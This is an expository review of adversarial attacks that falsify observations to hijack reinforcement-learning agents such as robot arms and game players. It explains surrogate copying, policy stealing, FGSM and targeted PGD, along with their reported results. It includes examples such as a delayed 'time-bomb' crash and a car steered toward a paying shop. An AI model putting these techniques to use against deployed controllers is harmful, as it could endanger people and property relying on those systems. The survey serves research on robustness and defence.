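# Imitation-based attacks on reinforcement-learning agents without the victim's network or a reward function

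## What the attacker sees, changes and lacks

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Applications include the magnetic control of plasma in nuclear fusion and the positioning of stratospheric balloons, according to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025). An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with such an agent, often by altering what it observes, to make it fail at its task or behave as the attacker chooses. Many known attacks require the attacker either to read the agent's neural network or to have a numerical score for the desired behaviour. Imitation-based attacks use recordings of behaviour instead.

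An attack can do harm without causing an obvious failure. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that an attacker slows down at one crossing to jam traffic in a chosen district, or steers toward a shop that pays for the visit. The car has no accident and may lose little of its own reward, so a defender who watches only the reward could miss the attack.

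The victim is the agent under attack. It has finished training, and its policy stays fixed. Corrupting the training itself, called poisoning, is a different problem with different remedies.

### The victim and its task

The example is a robot arm that closes a window. It comes from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a single model of robot arm, including separate tasks for closing and opening a window.

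At each moment the world is in some *state*, s. For the arm, the state is a list of 39 numbers, which according to *Meta-World* (2019) cover the gripper's position, how far open it is, where the relevant objects are, the same measurements from the moment before, and the goal. The arm then takes an *action*, a, which is a list of four numbers, three that move the gripper through space and one that sets the force of its fingers. The *policy*, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in practice it is a neural network. Many policies are partly random, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The environment then enters a new state, s′, and the cycle repeats.

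The agent receives a *reward* after each action. In the current version of Meta-World, the reward starts near 0 and reaches 10 when the arm has solved the task, with intermediate values that guide the arm toward the handle and then along the right path. An episode lasts at most 500 steps (*To Retain or to Adapt?*, 2026), so a perfect score is somewhat under 5,000. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in an episode, with or without the actions.

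Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Discounting favours policies that close the window sooner, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite if the task never ends.

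The state of the world and the agent's observation of it are, strictly, two different things. A robot with one camera, for example, cannot see behind itself. In the window task, the same 39 numbers serve as both state and observation, and the difference matters only when an attacker changes the numbers before they reach the policy.

### False observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard mathematical model of this kind of tampering, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker reads the true state s and chooses a false state ŝ. The victim receives ŝ and picks the action that its policy prescribes there. The environment then carries out that action from s, which the attacker has not changed. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from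 a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

Without a limit on the false state the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could show the victim anything at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow only false states from a set B(s) around the true one. The usual choice is

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

so that each of the 39 numbers may move by at most ε, the *attack budget*. A value of ε means little without its units. Yamabe and colleagues use 0.3, but on states that they have first standardised, which makes it roughly three tenths of the normal spread of each coordinate. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, set ε in the raw units of each simulator, and their budgets run from 0.003 in a driving task to 0.20 in some of the robot tasks. Nobody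 can rank the two attacks for subtlety by comparing these figures.

The attacker's rule for choosing the false state is the *perturbation policy*, ν. (The papers mostly call it the adversarial policy, a name that other work gives to a hostile player in a game.) Put the perturbation policy in front of the victim's policy and the two together behave like one policy, which Yamabe and colleagues write as

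(π∘ν)(a|s) = Σ ν(ŝ|s) π(a|ŝ), summed over the false states ŝ

The probability that the victim takes action a in true state s is the sum, over all false states, of the probability that the attacker shows that false state times the probability that the victim takes action a on receiving it. Suppose that the gripper is beside the handle and the attacker can choose between two false states. The victim pushes the window shut with probability 0.9 on receiving the first and 0.2 on receiving the second. If the attacker shows the second with probability 0.75, the probability of a push is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375.

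No mixture of those two false states can bring it below 0.2. This illustrates the main limit on every attack of this kind, which is that the attacker can only pick among the actions that the victim would take somewhere within ε of the true state. If the victim would not pull the handle open in any nearby state, no single false observation can make it do so. A sequence of false observations still might, because each induced action changes the true state and therefore which false states are within reach. A good perturbation policy therefore has to plan ahead, just as the victim's own policy does.

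A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network, although such networks are known to react wildly to tiny changes in their input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that crosses a grid toward a target with a reward of +1, past traps with a reward of −1. Its policy is an exact table, optimal for the task, yet an attacker who can misreport its position by a single cell can repeatedly lead it into a trap. A toy problem in the 2020 paper shows the same weakness with only three states. When the attacker swaps the labels of the states, the best policy gets no reward, while a random policy, which ignores its observations, gets as much as before. A policy is open to attack to the extent that its actions depend on its observations, and a useful policy cannot avoid that dependence entirely.

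Tampering with observations is one of several ways to attack a victim. In a two-player game, the attacker can instead make moves that change the true state, which the victim observes correctly.

### What the attacker knows of the victim

Attack papers classify attackers by their access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may still be able to send inputs to the model and read the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between the two, such as one where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

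For attacks on a fixed policy, white-box access matters because the attacker can read the network and compute gradients through it. With a gradient, the attacker can see which direction of change in each of the 39 numbers moves the victim's action most. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient attacks the greatest threat to neural networks whose inner workings the attacker can observe. The simplest gradient attack takes a single step along the gradient. Without the network, the attacker cannot compute the victim's gradient and must get the same information by some slower means.

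Yamabe and colleagues define the two weaker levels by what the attacker sees at each time step. An attacker with *black-box access* sees the victim's observations and actions, while one with *no-box access* sees only the observations. In the window task, a no-box attacker knows where the gripper and the handle are at every step but does not see the four numbers that the policy sends to the motors.

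The term "no-box" has a stricter meaning in work on image classifiers. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, use it for an attacker who cannot read the model, does not have its training set and sends it no queries. Their attacker has at most a few dozen images of the same general kind as those in the training set, trains a small model on them, and hopes that pictures that fool this model will also fool the real one. The attack cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100 per cent to 15.4 per cent, using ten face images to make each doctored picture. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) still uses the strict meaning, for attacks on face matching, and calls the setting the most restrictive in the literature.

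The no-box attacker of Yamabe and colleagues is much better placed, because it trains the perturbation policy by running the real victim on falsified observations thousands of times and watching which states follow. Such *victim-in-the-loop training* amounts to querying the victim, even if the attacker never sees the victim's actions directly. Fan and colleagues count any evaluation of the attacked policy during training or search as a query. By that standard, the "no-box" attack makes queries, whereas their own attack, called "black-box" in the paper's title, makes none. From here on, "no-box" has the weaker sense, meaning only that the attacker does not see the victim's actions. Whether the attacker also needs the victim in the loop is a separate question that often matters more in practice, because someone who can watch a delivery robot in the street does not necessarily have a copy to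 experiment on.

### What tells the attacker that the attack is working

Access determines what an attacker can read or compute, but not how the attacker learns that one false observation was better than another. The attacker needs some kind of guide for that. Papers often conflate these two questions, as if an attack that works without access to the victim's network must have few requirements.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 attack shows why needing the victim's network and needing a reward function should be treated as separate requirements. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim and runs it as part of the environment. But the attacker trains the perturbation policy by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward at every step. This reward needs no extra design, because the attacker wants the victim to do badly and can use the victim's own reward with the sign reversed.

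Negating the victim's reward fails when the attacker wants a specific behaviour. A robot arm that has not closed a window may just be waving about in the air, which scores as badly on the closing task as opening the window does. Yamabe and colleagues point out that in Meta-World the reward for opening the window is not the negative of the reward for closing it, so an attacker who wants the window open must write a second reward function. The benchmark's history suggests that this is hard. Specialists who knew the simulator and had time to test their work wrote both the original rewards and the set that replaced them. McLean and colleagues later trained the same algorithms on both sets, and PaCo, a method for learning several tasks at once, had a success rate of 26.2 per cent on ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new.

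Another possible guide for the attacker is a *target policy*, a working network that already behaves in the desired way. At each step, the attacker searches for the false state that makes the victim's action most like the target's. In the version Yamabe and colleagues test, this search takes gradients through the victim, so it requires white-box access. A third option is preference labels, for which someone compares pairs of short trajectories and marks the one closer to what the attacker wants. According to Yamabe and colleagues, the existing attack of this type usually takes thousands of labels and also needs the victim's network.

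The last guide is a set of *demonstrations*, which are trajectories that the attacker learns from. For the window task, these would be a few recorded episodes of an arm opening the window. Someone who can open a window, or steer a robot arm through the motion by remote control, can record these even if they can't define a numerical score for comparing attempts. Researchers who test the attack still compute a score on the attacker's task, the *attack reward*, but they use it only to measure the result and don't give it to the attacker.

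### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". In an attack, the expert may be the victim itself or another agent demonstrating behavior the victim's owner does not want.

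The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the expert's action from the state. Training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which raises the probability of the actions the expert took. The attacker needs only the recordings, without a simulator or further contact with anyone.

Behaviour cloning is weak when the cloned policy has to act on its own. A small error moves the arm a centimetre off the recorded path, into a state the recordings don't cover. The network usually errs again there, and the arm drifts further. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that for this reason behaviour cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

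Their own method, GAIL, instead trains two networks against each other. The "adversarial" in its name refers to this contest, not to attackers. One network is the learner's policy. The other is a *discriminator*, which receives a state and an action and estimates whether the pair came from the demonstrations or from the learner. Repeatedly, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator improves at telling its behaviour from the expert's, and the learner then changes its policy to pass for the expert more often. The learner never needs a reward from the environment or further answers from the expert.

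The discriminator's estimate can stand in for the missing reward. In the version that Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out, the discriminator's output c(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair is the expert's, and the learner earns

r(s,a) = log c(s,a) − log(1 − c(s,a))

A pair that the discriminator rates 80 per cent likely to be the expert's gets a reward of about 1.4, one rated 50 per cent likely gets 0, and one rated 20 per cent likely gets about −1.4. For an ideal discriminator, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. The learner is therefore rewarded for visiting pairs that the expert visits more often than it does. Because the comparison covers whole trajectories, a learner that has strayed from the expert's path has an incentive to return to it, which behaviour cloning does not provide.

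The original papers sometimes reverse these labels. Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives high values to the learner, and Yamabe and colleagues follow that convention. Most modern software gives high values to the expert, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The reversal changes the signs in the formulas but not the method.

Some demonstrations contain both states and actions, while others contain only states. Learning from states alone is generally harder, because the learner must work out how to get from each state to the next. In that case, the discriminator classifies pairs of successive states, (s, s′). How much information is lost by leaving out the actions depends on the environment. If the same action in the same state always has the same effect, the learner can infer a good deal about the action from the states before and after it.

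State-only demonstrations also have an advantage. Burnwal and colleagues point out that recorded actions are useful only to a learner with the same body and dynamics. A slow robot cannot repeat a fast robot's commands, though it may be able to pass through the same positions. The attacker's choice depends on access too. A discriminator compares the victim's behaviour with the demonstrations, and an attacker who cannot see the victim's actions has nothing to compare with the demonstrated actions. An attacker with no-box access therefore learns from states alone, even when the demonstrations include actions.

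### Copying the victim, and making the victim copy

Attackers have used imitation learning in two different ways. In the older one, the victim is the expert being imitated. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) passively record a victim's behavior, train an imitation of it, called a *surrogate*, and then devise their attack against the surrogate. The attacker can read all of the surrogate's parameters and compute its gradients, which gives a form of white-box access to a model that resembles the victim. The demonstrations must include the victim's actions. They show what the victim ordinarily does but don't show what the attacker wants it to do instead, so the attacker needs guidance from another source, and Behzadan and Hsu's attacker also observes the victim's reward.

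In the newer use, by Yamabe and colleagues, the demonstrations record the behaviour that the attacker wants. The attacker trains the perturbation policy ν so that the composite π∘ν, the victim acting on false observations, resembles the demonstrations. The victim's network does not change. For example, an arm trained to close windows still applies the rule it learned, but to slightly wrong positions, and if the attack succeeds, it opens the window.

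An attack that relies on a surrogate can fail because the surrogate matches the victim on the recorded states but differs from it where the attack takes place. A false observation that fools the surrogate then has no effect on the victim. An attacker who trains against the real victim avoids this problem but needs access to the victim during training, and may find that no combination of actions possible within the budget reproduces the behaviour in the recordings.

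## Attacks that first copy the victim from its recorded behaviour

A surrogate lets the attacker test false observations without being noticed, but building one requires a set of recordings and some computing time. Researchers first tried this on reinforcement-learning agents around 2019, in video games and small control problems. Others have since reused the idea. Fan and colleagues train a surrogate on recordings of safe behaviour, and some attackers in two-player games train against an imitation of their opponent. The early experiments are now mostly of historical interest, but they measure how well an attack transfers from the surrogate to the victim.

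### Copying a controller that balances a pole

Behzadan and Hsu tested their attacks in CartPole, a simulation in which a cart keeps a pole upright by pushing left or right at every step. The state has four numbers, and the victim earns one point per step until the pole falls or the episode ends at step 500. The three victims used DQN, A2C and PPO2. DQN (deep Q-network) takes the action with the highest estimated value Q(s,a), which is the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A2C and PPO2 learn the probabilities of actions directly and use a value estimate only to guide training. The attacker recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of each victim's behaviour.

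From these recordings the attacker trained a copy with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a method that Hester and colleagues published in 2018 to give an agent a head start from expert examples. The copy is a network that estimates Q(s,a), and its training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁J_n(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

J_DQ penalises any gap between the estimated value of an action and what the recording implies, namely the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. J_n makes the same comparison over ten steps, with ten recorded rewards. J_L2 keeps the network's weights small. The imitation happens in J_E:

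J_E(Q) = maxₐ[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the victim took, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim pushed left, and the copy assigns a value of 5.0 to left and 4.5 to right. The copy already ranks the two correctly, but the loss is still (4.5 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 0.3, so training widens the gap until the value of left is 0.8 higher than that of right.

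Two of the four terms use the victim's rewards, so this attack is not reward-free. Behzadan and Hsu also give the attacker a replica of the environment, where the copy continues training after learning from the recordings. An attacker with the rewards and the replica could train a competent CartPole agent without any recordings. The recordings make that agent resemble a particular victim.

In the first of two attacks, the attacker uses the copy's values to decide when to interfere. A second agent learns, at each step, either to leave the observation alone or to make the victim take the action to which the copy assigns the lowest value. This agent loses one point for each intervention and receives, at the end, every point that the victim failed to earn. As written, the training procedure takes only the value function from the copy. At steps without an intervention, the action still comes from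 the victim's policy, so the attacker needs access to the victim during training or has to rely on the copy for those actions too.

In the second attack, the attacker uses the copy to compute false observations and shows them to the victim.

| Victim | Recorded steps | Points lost per episode | Interventions per episode | False observations that transferred, per 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.7 | 7.1 | 175.1 |
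| DQN | 2,500 | 488.1 | 8.1 | 78.2 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.9 | 8.5 | 156.4 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.6 | 8.7 | 151.5 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.2 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.2 | 8.7 | 173.9 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.2 | 7.8 | 113.0 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.6 | 7.3 | 74.7 |

Measured by points lost, which the paper calls "regret", a copy made from 1,000 recorded steps (two full episodes) is nearly as good as one made from 5,000. But the experiment makes a large loss easy to cause. Behzadan and Hsu assume that every intervention succeeds, whether or not any false observation would induce the action the attacker wants. CartPole has only two actions, so the worst one is usually the one the victim would not choose. A loss of 490 points means that the pole fell after about ten steps, most of them with an intervention. The pole falls about as quickly if the cart is pushed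 the same way at every step, which an attacker could do without a copy. The loss therefore reflects how easily the pole falls and is very little evidence of the copy's quality.

The second attack tests the first one's assumption that false observations that fool the copy also fool the victim. At each state, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to the copy. This shifts every number in the observation by a fixed amount, here 0.01, in the direction that most weakens the copy's preferred action. If the copy's action changes, the attacker presents the same false observation to the victim and counts a transfer if the victim's action also changes.

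With 5,000 recorded steps, false observations transferred from the copy to the victim at roughly a third of the steps in an episode. With 1,000, transfers to the DQN victim almost stopped. Transfers to A2C barely fell between 5,000 and 2,500 recorded steps but then dropped sharply, while PPO2 still had 75 transfers at 1,000. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the trend to the two networks becoming more alike as the copy sees more of the data the victim trained on. Their count leaves some doubt about this, because it does not separate false observations that failed to change the copy's action from those that changed the copy's action but not the victim's. It also does not measure how many points the victim would have lost through the changed actions.

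As a remedy, they proposed, but did not test, having the victim choose at random among all actions whose value is within a set tolerance of the best, which would make recordings of its behaviour less informative. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would add the actions outside that tolerance instead.

### Richer recordings and poorer ones

A recorded action reveals which option the victim ranked first and nothing about the others. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their attacker more than that. For each observation, the attacker reads the victim's Q-values for all the actions and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The loss for one state is

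L = Σₐ pₐ ln( pₐ / qₐ ), with p = softmax(Q_victim / τ) and q = softmax(Q_surrogate)

The softmax function turns a list of values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the loss is zero when the two lists agree. The temperature τ sets how much weight the lower-ranked actions keep. In TORCS, a driving simulator where the victim chooses among nine actions, every observation gives the attacker nine numbers to match instead of one label. The attacker can see from these numbers where two actions are nearly tied and a small perturbation is likely to be enough to change the victim's choice.

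Xiao and colleagues class the attack as black-box because the attacker needs neither the victim's architecture nor its parameters. The attacker does need the values the network assigns to actions, so the attack is not black-box in the sense used here. Someone watching a delivery robot turn left cannot see the value its network assigned to turning right.

The victims played the Atari games Pong and Enduro, controlled the simulated bodies HalfCheetah and Hopper, and drove in TORCS. They performed competently without an attack, scoring a perfect 21 in Pong and about 1,721 points in TORCS. The attacker applied FGSM to the surrogate with a budget of 0.005 or 0.01 (0.05 or 0.1 in TORCS) on observations scaled from 0 to 1. In TORCS, attacks through the surrogate did more damage than attacks through an agent that the attacker had trained independently for the same task, whether or not the surrogate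 had the victim's architecture. Copying the specific victim therefore helped, at least for an attacker who could read its Q-values.

The same paper also shows why an attacker who can query the victim might still train a surrogate. The attacker can estimate the victim's gradient directly by nudging each pixel up and then down and comparing the outputs, but a single gradient for an 84-by-84-pixel image takes 14,112 queries. Searching for sensitive pixels near those already found cut the number to about 1,200 in the quickest version and about 6,000 in the most thorough. Xiao and colleagues still judged both methods too slow for real-time use, whereas a trained surrogate provides a gradient at every step without any queries.

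*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the attacker very little information. The attacker watches 500 episodes and records only states and actions. It has no rewards, no copy of the environment and no knowledge of how the victim learned, and it never queries the victim while building the surrogate. Of the early surrogate-based attacks, this one comes closest to working from recordings alone.

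The surrogate is a sequence-to-sequence network that predicts the victim's next action, or its next ten, from its recent states and actions and the current state. On episodes held back from training, with DQN victims, it predicted the next action correctly 97 per cent of the time in Pong, 93 per cent in CartPole and 86 per cent in Space Invaders. For predictions of the next ten actions, the accuracies were 97, 83 and 82 per cent respectively.

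The attacker then uses FGSM, or a variant that takes several smaller steps, to perturb only the current observation, since past observations are already in the victim's memory. In CartPole, these perturbations flipped the victim's action more often than random noise of the same size. But in all three games, the attack lowered the victim's score hardly more than noise did, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that "nothing significantly outperforms random jamming". They criticised earlier work on such attacks for leaving out this comparison, which is also missing from Behzadan and Hsu's paper.

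A flipped action often does little harm because the victim can correct itself one step later, so serious damage depends on which mistake the attack causes and when. Zhao and colleagues found that results varied widely with the state in which the attack began, and they suggest that an agent far from any hazard is harder to make fail. Random noise does not always work as well, however. In TORCS, Xiao and colleagues found that applying one random pattern to every frame was ineffective, while a pattern computed from estimated gradients worked.

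Predicting ten actions ahead also allowed what Zhao and colleagues call a time-bomb attack, in which a single false observation is meant to change an action several steps later. Their example is a truck full of explosive fuel that crashes five seconds after the attacker interferes, which gives the attacker time to get away. The surrogate had learned from a DQN agent, and the victims were A2C agents and agents trained with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. With perturbation budgets above 0.7, the later action changed more than 70 per cent of the time for every agent and game. Those budgets are very large compared with the paper's own example of an invisible perturbation, which has a size of 0.01. The measure is also lenient, since a game that has gone down a different path will often call for a different action anyway.

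### Stealing the policy itself

Copying a trained agent can harm the company that sells it even if nobody attacks the original. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) treats this kind of theft as imitation learning. The thief runs the victim in its normal environment and sees states and actions, but no Q-values or probabilities. The theft succeeds if the copy's expected return is within δ of the victim's and the expected distance between the two policies' action distributions is at most ξ. The copy must therefore perform about as well as the victim and also behave like it, including its mistakes.

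They then prove that theft succeeds if the imitation-learning method is good enough and the copy comes from the same class of policies as the victim. In practice, they take this to mean that the thief should use the victim's training algorithm. The thief does not know which algorithm that was, so the attack first identifies it. In each environment, Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from every agent and trained a classifier on the resulting 12,500 sequences. Given 200 actions in CartPole, the classifier identified the algorithm correctly 82.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54 per cent for the ACER algorithm to 99 per cent for PPO.

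In the second stage, the thief runs GAIL, training the learner with the identified algorithm, and repeats this until the copy's return matches the victim's. For a PPO victim in CartPole, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the victim's, with a divergence below 0.05 on 97 per cent of states (0 means identical). An agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the victim. When the thief used the wrong algorithm, the copy rarely reached the victim's return.

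The attacker never sees the victim's rewards but does use the task's reward, to train 250 agents for the classifier and later to check the finished copy. GAIL also requires running the learner in the environment. The attack therefore suits a competitor with a simulator better than someone who can only record the victim.

Chen and colleagues also used their copies to attack. In Pong, they computed 1,000 false observations on each model, using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.15, and showed them to the victims. More of these observations succeeded when they were computed on a copy from the victim's own algorithm family. But the models from other families were agents trained from scratch, not copies, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of copying from that of sharing an algorithm.

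Stealthy Imitation, a policy-stealing method from 2024, does not need access to the environment. The attacker can send the victim any input and read the action, but does not know which states the victim normally encounters. Most lists of 39 numbers do not describe a possible position of a robot arm and its window, and a copy that matches the victim on such inputs may be useless on real ones. The attacker therefore has to guess the distribution of real states as well as copy the policy.

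The guessing relies on the victim being harder to imitate on states like those it meets in operation. The attacker fits its own reward model, which does not come from the victim's task, to help move the queries toward such states. On a range of high-dimensional control tasks, the method did better than earlier data-free model-stealing methods adapted to policies. This result concerns only theft and does not show that false observations computed on such a copy would work on the original. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), groups this work with that of Behzadan and Hsu and that of Chen and colleagues, and describes research on extracting deep reinforcement-learning agents as still limited.

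### Why transfer works, and when it breaks

FGSM makes the basic mechanism easy to see. Let L̃ be the copy's loss, which is large when the copy abandons its preferred action, and L the same quantity for the victim. The attacker computes

ŝ = s + ε · sign( ∇ₛL̃ )

and for a small ε the effect on the victim is approximately

L(ŝ) − L(s) ≈ ε Σᵢ (∂L/∂sᵢ) · sign( ∂L̃/∂sᵢ )

Each coordinate pushes the victim away from its action if the copy's gradient and the victim's have the same sign there, and back towards it if they differ. If the victim is equally sensitive to all coordinates and the signs agree on 60 per cent of them, the attack has 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of the effect it would have with the victim's own gradient, whereas the effects of random signs cancel out on average.

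A crude copy can therefore be enough, particularly when observations have thousands of coordinates and small effects add up. Even unrelated networks should show some agreement, because the task itself makes certain inputs important. In Pong, for example, any good player's actions depend on where the ball is.

A copy can match the victim in every recorded state and still have a different gradient, because the gradient depends on how the output changes in nearby states, which may never occur. Suppose that in every recording of the window task the gripper is touching the handle, so their recorded positions always change together. The victim may have learned to act on the gripper's position and the copy on the handle's. They will still choose the same actions in all the recordings, including those held out for testing. But an attacker who relies on the copy's gradient will falsify the handle's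 position, which will not affect the victim. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but a few in which the gripper lets go of the handle would.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows this gap, although they ran it for another purpose. An owner can watermark an agent by training it to give prescribed responses in a sequence of abnormal states (five in this experiment) that never come up in normal use. If a suspected copy gives the same responses, the owner has evidence of theft. The stolen copies earned as much reward as the watermarked originals in ordinary CartPole but behaved quite differently in the watermark states. This difference removes the evidence of theft, but it is a problem for an attacker who relies on the copy, because false observations may well present the kind of state in which the copy and the victim behave differently.

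Once the attack starts to work, each induced action takes the victim further from the situations in the recordings. The copy's predictions become less accurate, and the false observations computed from them become less effective. Zhao and colleagues saw their attacks weaken over time and suspected this was the cause. They add that recordings of a competent victim contain few mistakes, so the attacker learns little about how the victim recovers from them. An attacker who wants to induce a particular unusual action has the same problem, because the recordings don't show the victim taking it.

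Errors also build up when the attacker uses the copy to plan. If each prediction is correct 97 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that ten in a row are correct is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, the probability is about 35 per cent.

### Transfer between robot policies

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence, but its victims learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The attacker's surrogate is also another policy for the same task, not a copy of the victim. The study is therefore evidence about whether attacks transfer between policies, not about copying the victim.

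The attacker computes a single pattern that raises the surrogate's loss over a set of demonstrations, changing no pixel by more than 16/256 of its range. During the attack, the attacker adds this pattern to every camera image the victim receives. The tasks are to lift a cube, to move a can into a bin and to fit a square nut onto a rod. The table gives the victim's success rate, in per cent, first with random noise and then with the most damaging pattern from a policy of a different type. Each figure for a transferred pattern comes from 90 trials.

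| Victim | Cube: noise | Cube: transfer | Can: noise | Can: transfer | Nut: noise | Nut: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 100 | 93 | 72 | 1 | 64 | 4 |
| LSTM-GMM (adds a memory) | 41 | 11 | 83 | 11 | 41 | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy (refines a random action in steps) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 31 | 96 | 87 |
| VQ-BeT (a transformer) | 100 | 99 | 93 | 50 | 68 | 22 |

(The table leaves out the fifth type, implicit behaviour cloning, which almost never managed the can or the nut even without an attack.)

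Transfer barely worked on the easy task. The paper's headline figure for it, a reduction of up to 88 per cent, comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95 per cent to 11. Random noise alone cut the same policy's success rate to 41 per cent, with a very wide spread between runs. The can and nut tasks give much better evidence, because plain behaviour cloning coped with noise there but failed almost completely under a transferred pattern.

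The choice of surrogate made a large difference. Patterns computed on Diffusion Policy did the most damage to each of the other three victims on both of the harder tasks, but patterns from the other types hardly affected Diffusion Policy on the nut task. A pattern from a separately trained Diffusion Policy cut the victim's success there to 12 per cent. Matching the victim's type usually helped, as Chen and colleagues had found in Pong. However, on the can task, a pattern from Diffusion Policy damaged LSTM-GMM more than one from another LSTM-GMM did.

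All the policies process images with the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, which may account for much of the transfer. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the cause is shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or the demands of the task. If it is the image network, these results are weak evidence about an arm whose policy takes 39 numbers as input. The experiments also tested only whether an attack could make the arm fail. An attack succeeded if the can missed the bin, wherever it ended up, and nobody tried to make the arm put it in a particular place.

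## Attacks that need the victim's network or a reward function

An attacker who wants a robot arm to put a can in a chosen place, and not merely miss the bin, needs a description of that behaviour and a way to find false observations that produce it. Five earlier attacks meet these needs in different ways. Yamabe and colleagues compared three of them (targeted PGD, SA-RL and PA-AD) with their own demonstration-only attack and discussed the other two, CopyCAT and RAT. All except SA-RL require the victim's network, and SA-RL requires a reward function instead.

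### Copying a target policy one step at a time

The simplest way to use a target policy is to match its action at every step. *Targeted projected gradient descent*, or targeted PGD, searches for the false state

ŝ = argmin d( π(·|ŝ), π_tgt(·|s) ), over all ŝ in B(s)

where d measures how far apart the two policies' actions are. Yamabe and colleagues use the squared distance

L(ŝ) = ‖ a(ŝ) − a_tgt ‖²

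Here a(ŝ) stands for the four numbers that the victim sends to the motors on receiving ŝ, and a_tgt for the target's four numbers. The search starts from the true state with a small random shift and repeats one update 30 times:

ŝ ← clip( ŝ − (ε/30) · sign(∇L(ŝ)), s − ε, s + ε )

Each update moves all 39 coordinates by a thirtieth of the budget in the direction that reduces the loss, then clips any coordinate that exceeds the budget. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) describes the general method as repeated FGSM. Targeted PGD reverses the sign of the step to move the victim toward an action instead of away from one.

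The attacker needs the network for the gradient, which by the chain rule is

∇L(ŝ) = 2 Jᵀ ( a(ŝ) − a_tgt )

J is a table of 4 × 39 slopes, one for the effect of each coordinate on each motor command. An attacker who can read the network gets all of them in one backward pass. With only queries, the attacker would have to nudge every coordinate up and down, which takes 78 queries per update and 2,340 for a single false observation. An attacker with black-box access as defined here can't make these queries, because the victim takes only one action per step before the environment changes.

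The attacker must also be able to query the target policy in any state, because the attacked arm soon reaches positions that neither the victim's policy nor the target policy would reach by itself. Recordings of the target contain no actions for those positions. An attacker with only recordings could use them to train a clone of the target policy, but the clone would be least reliable in those positions.

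Targeted PGD needs a target policy. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) first train a "deceptive policy" that explores the environment to find the worst the agent could do, then steer the victim toward it. An attacker with a different aim can write the target policy by hand or train it. Training it by reinforcement learning requires a reward function, so in that case the attack still needs a reward, but at an earlier stage.

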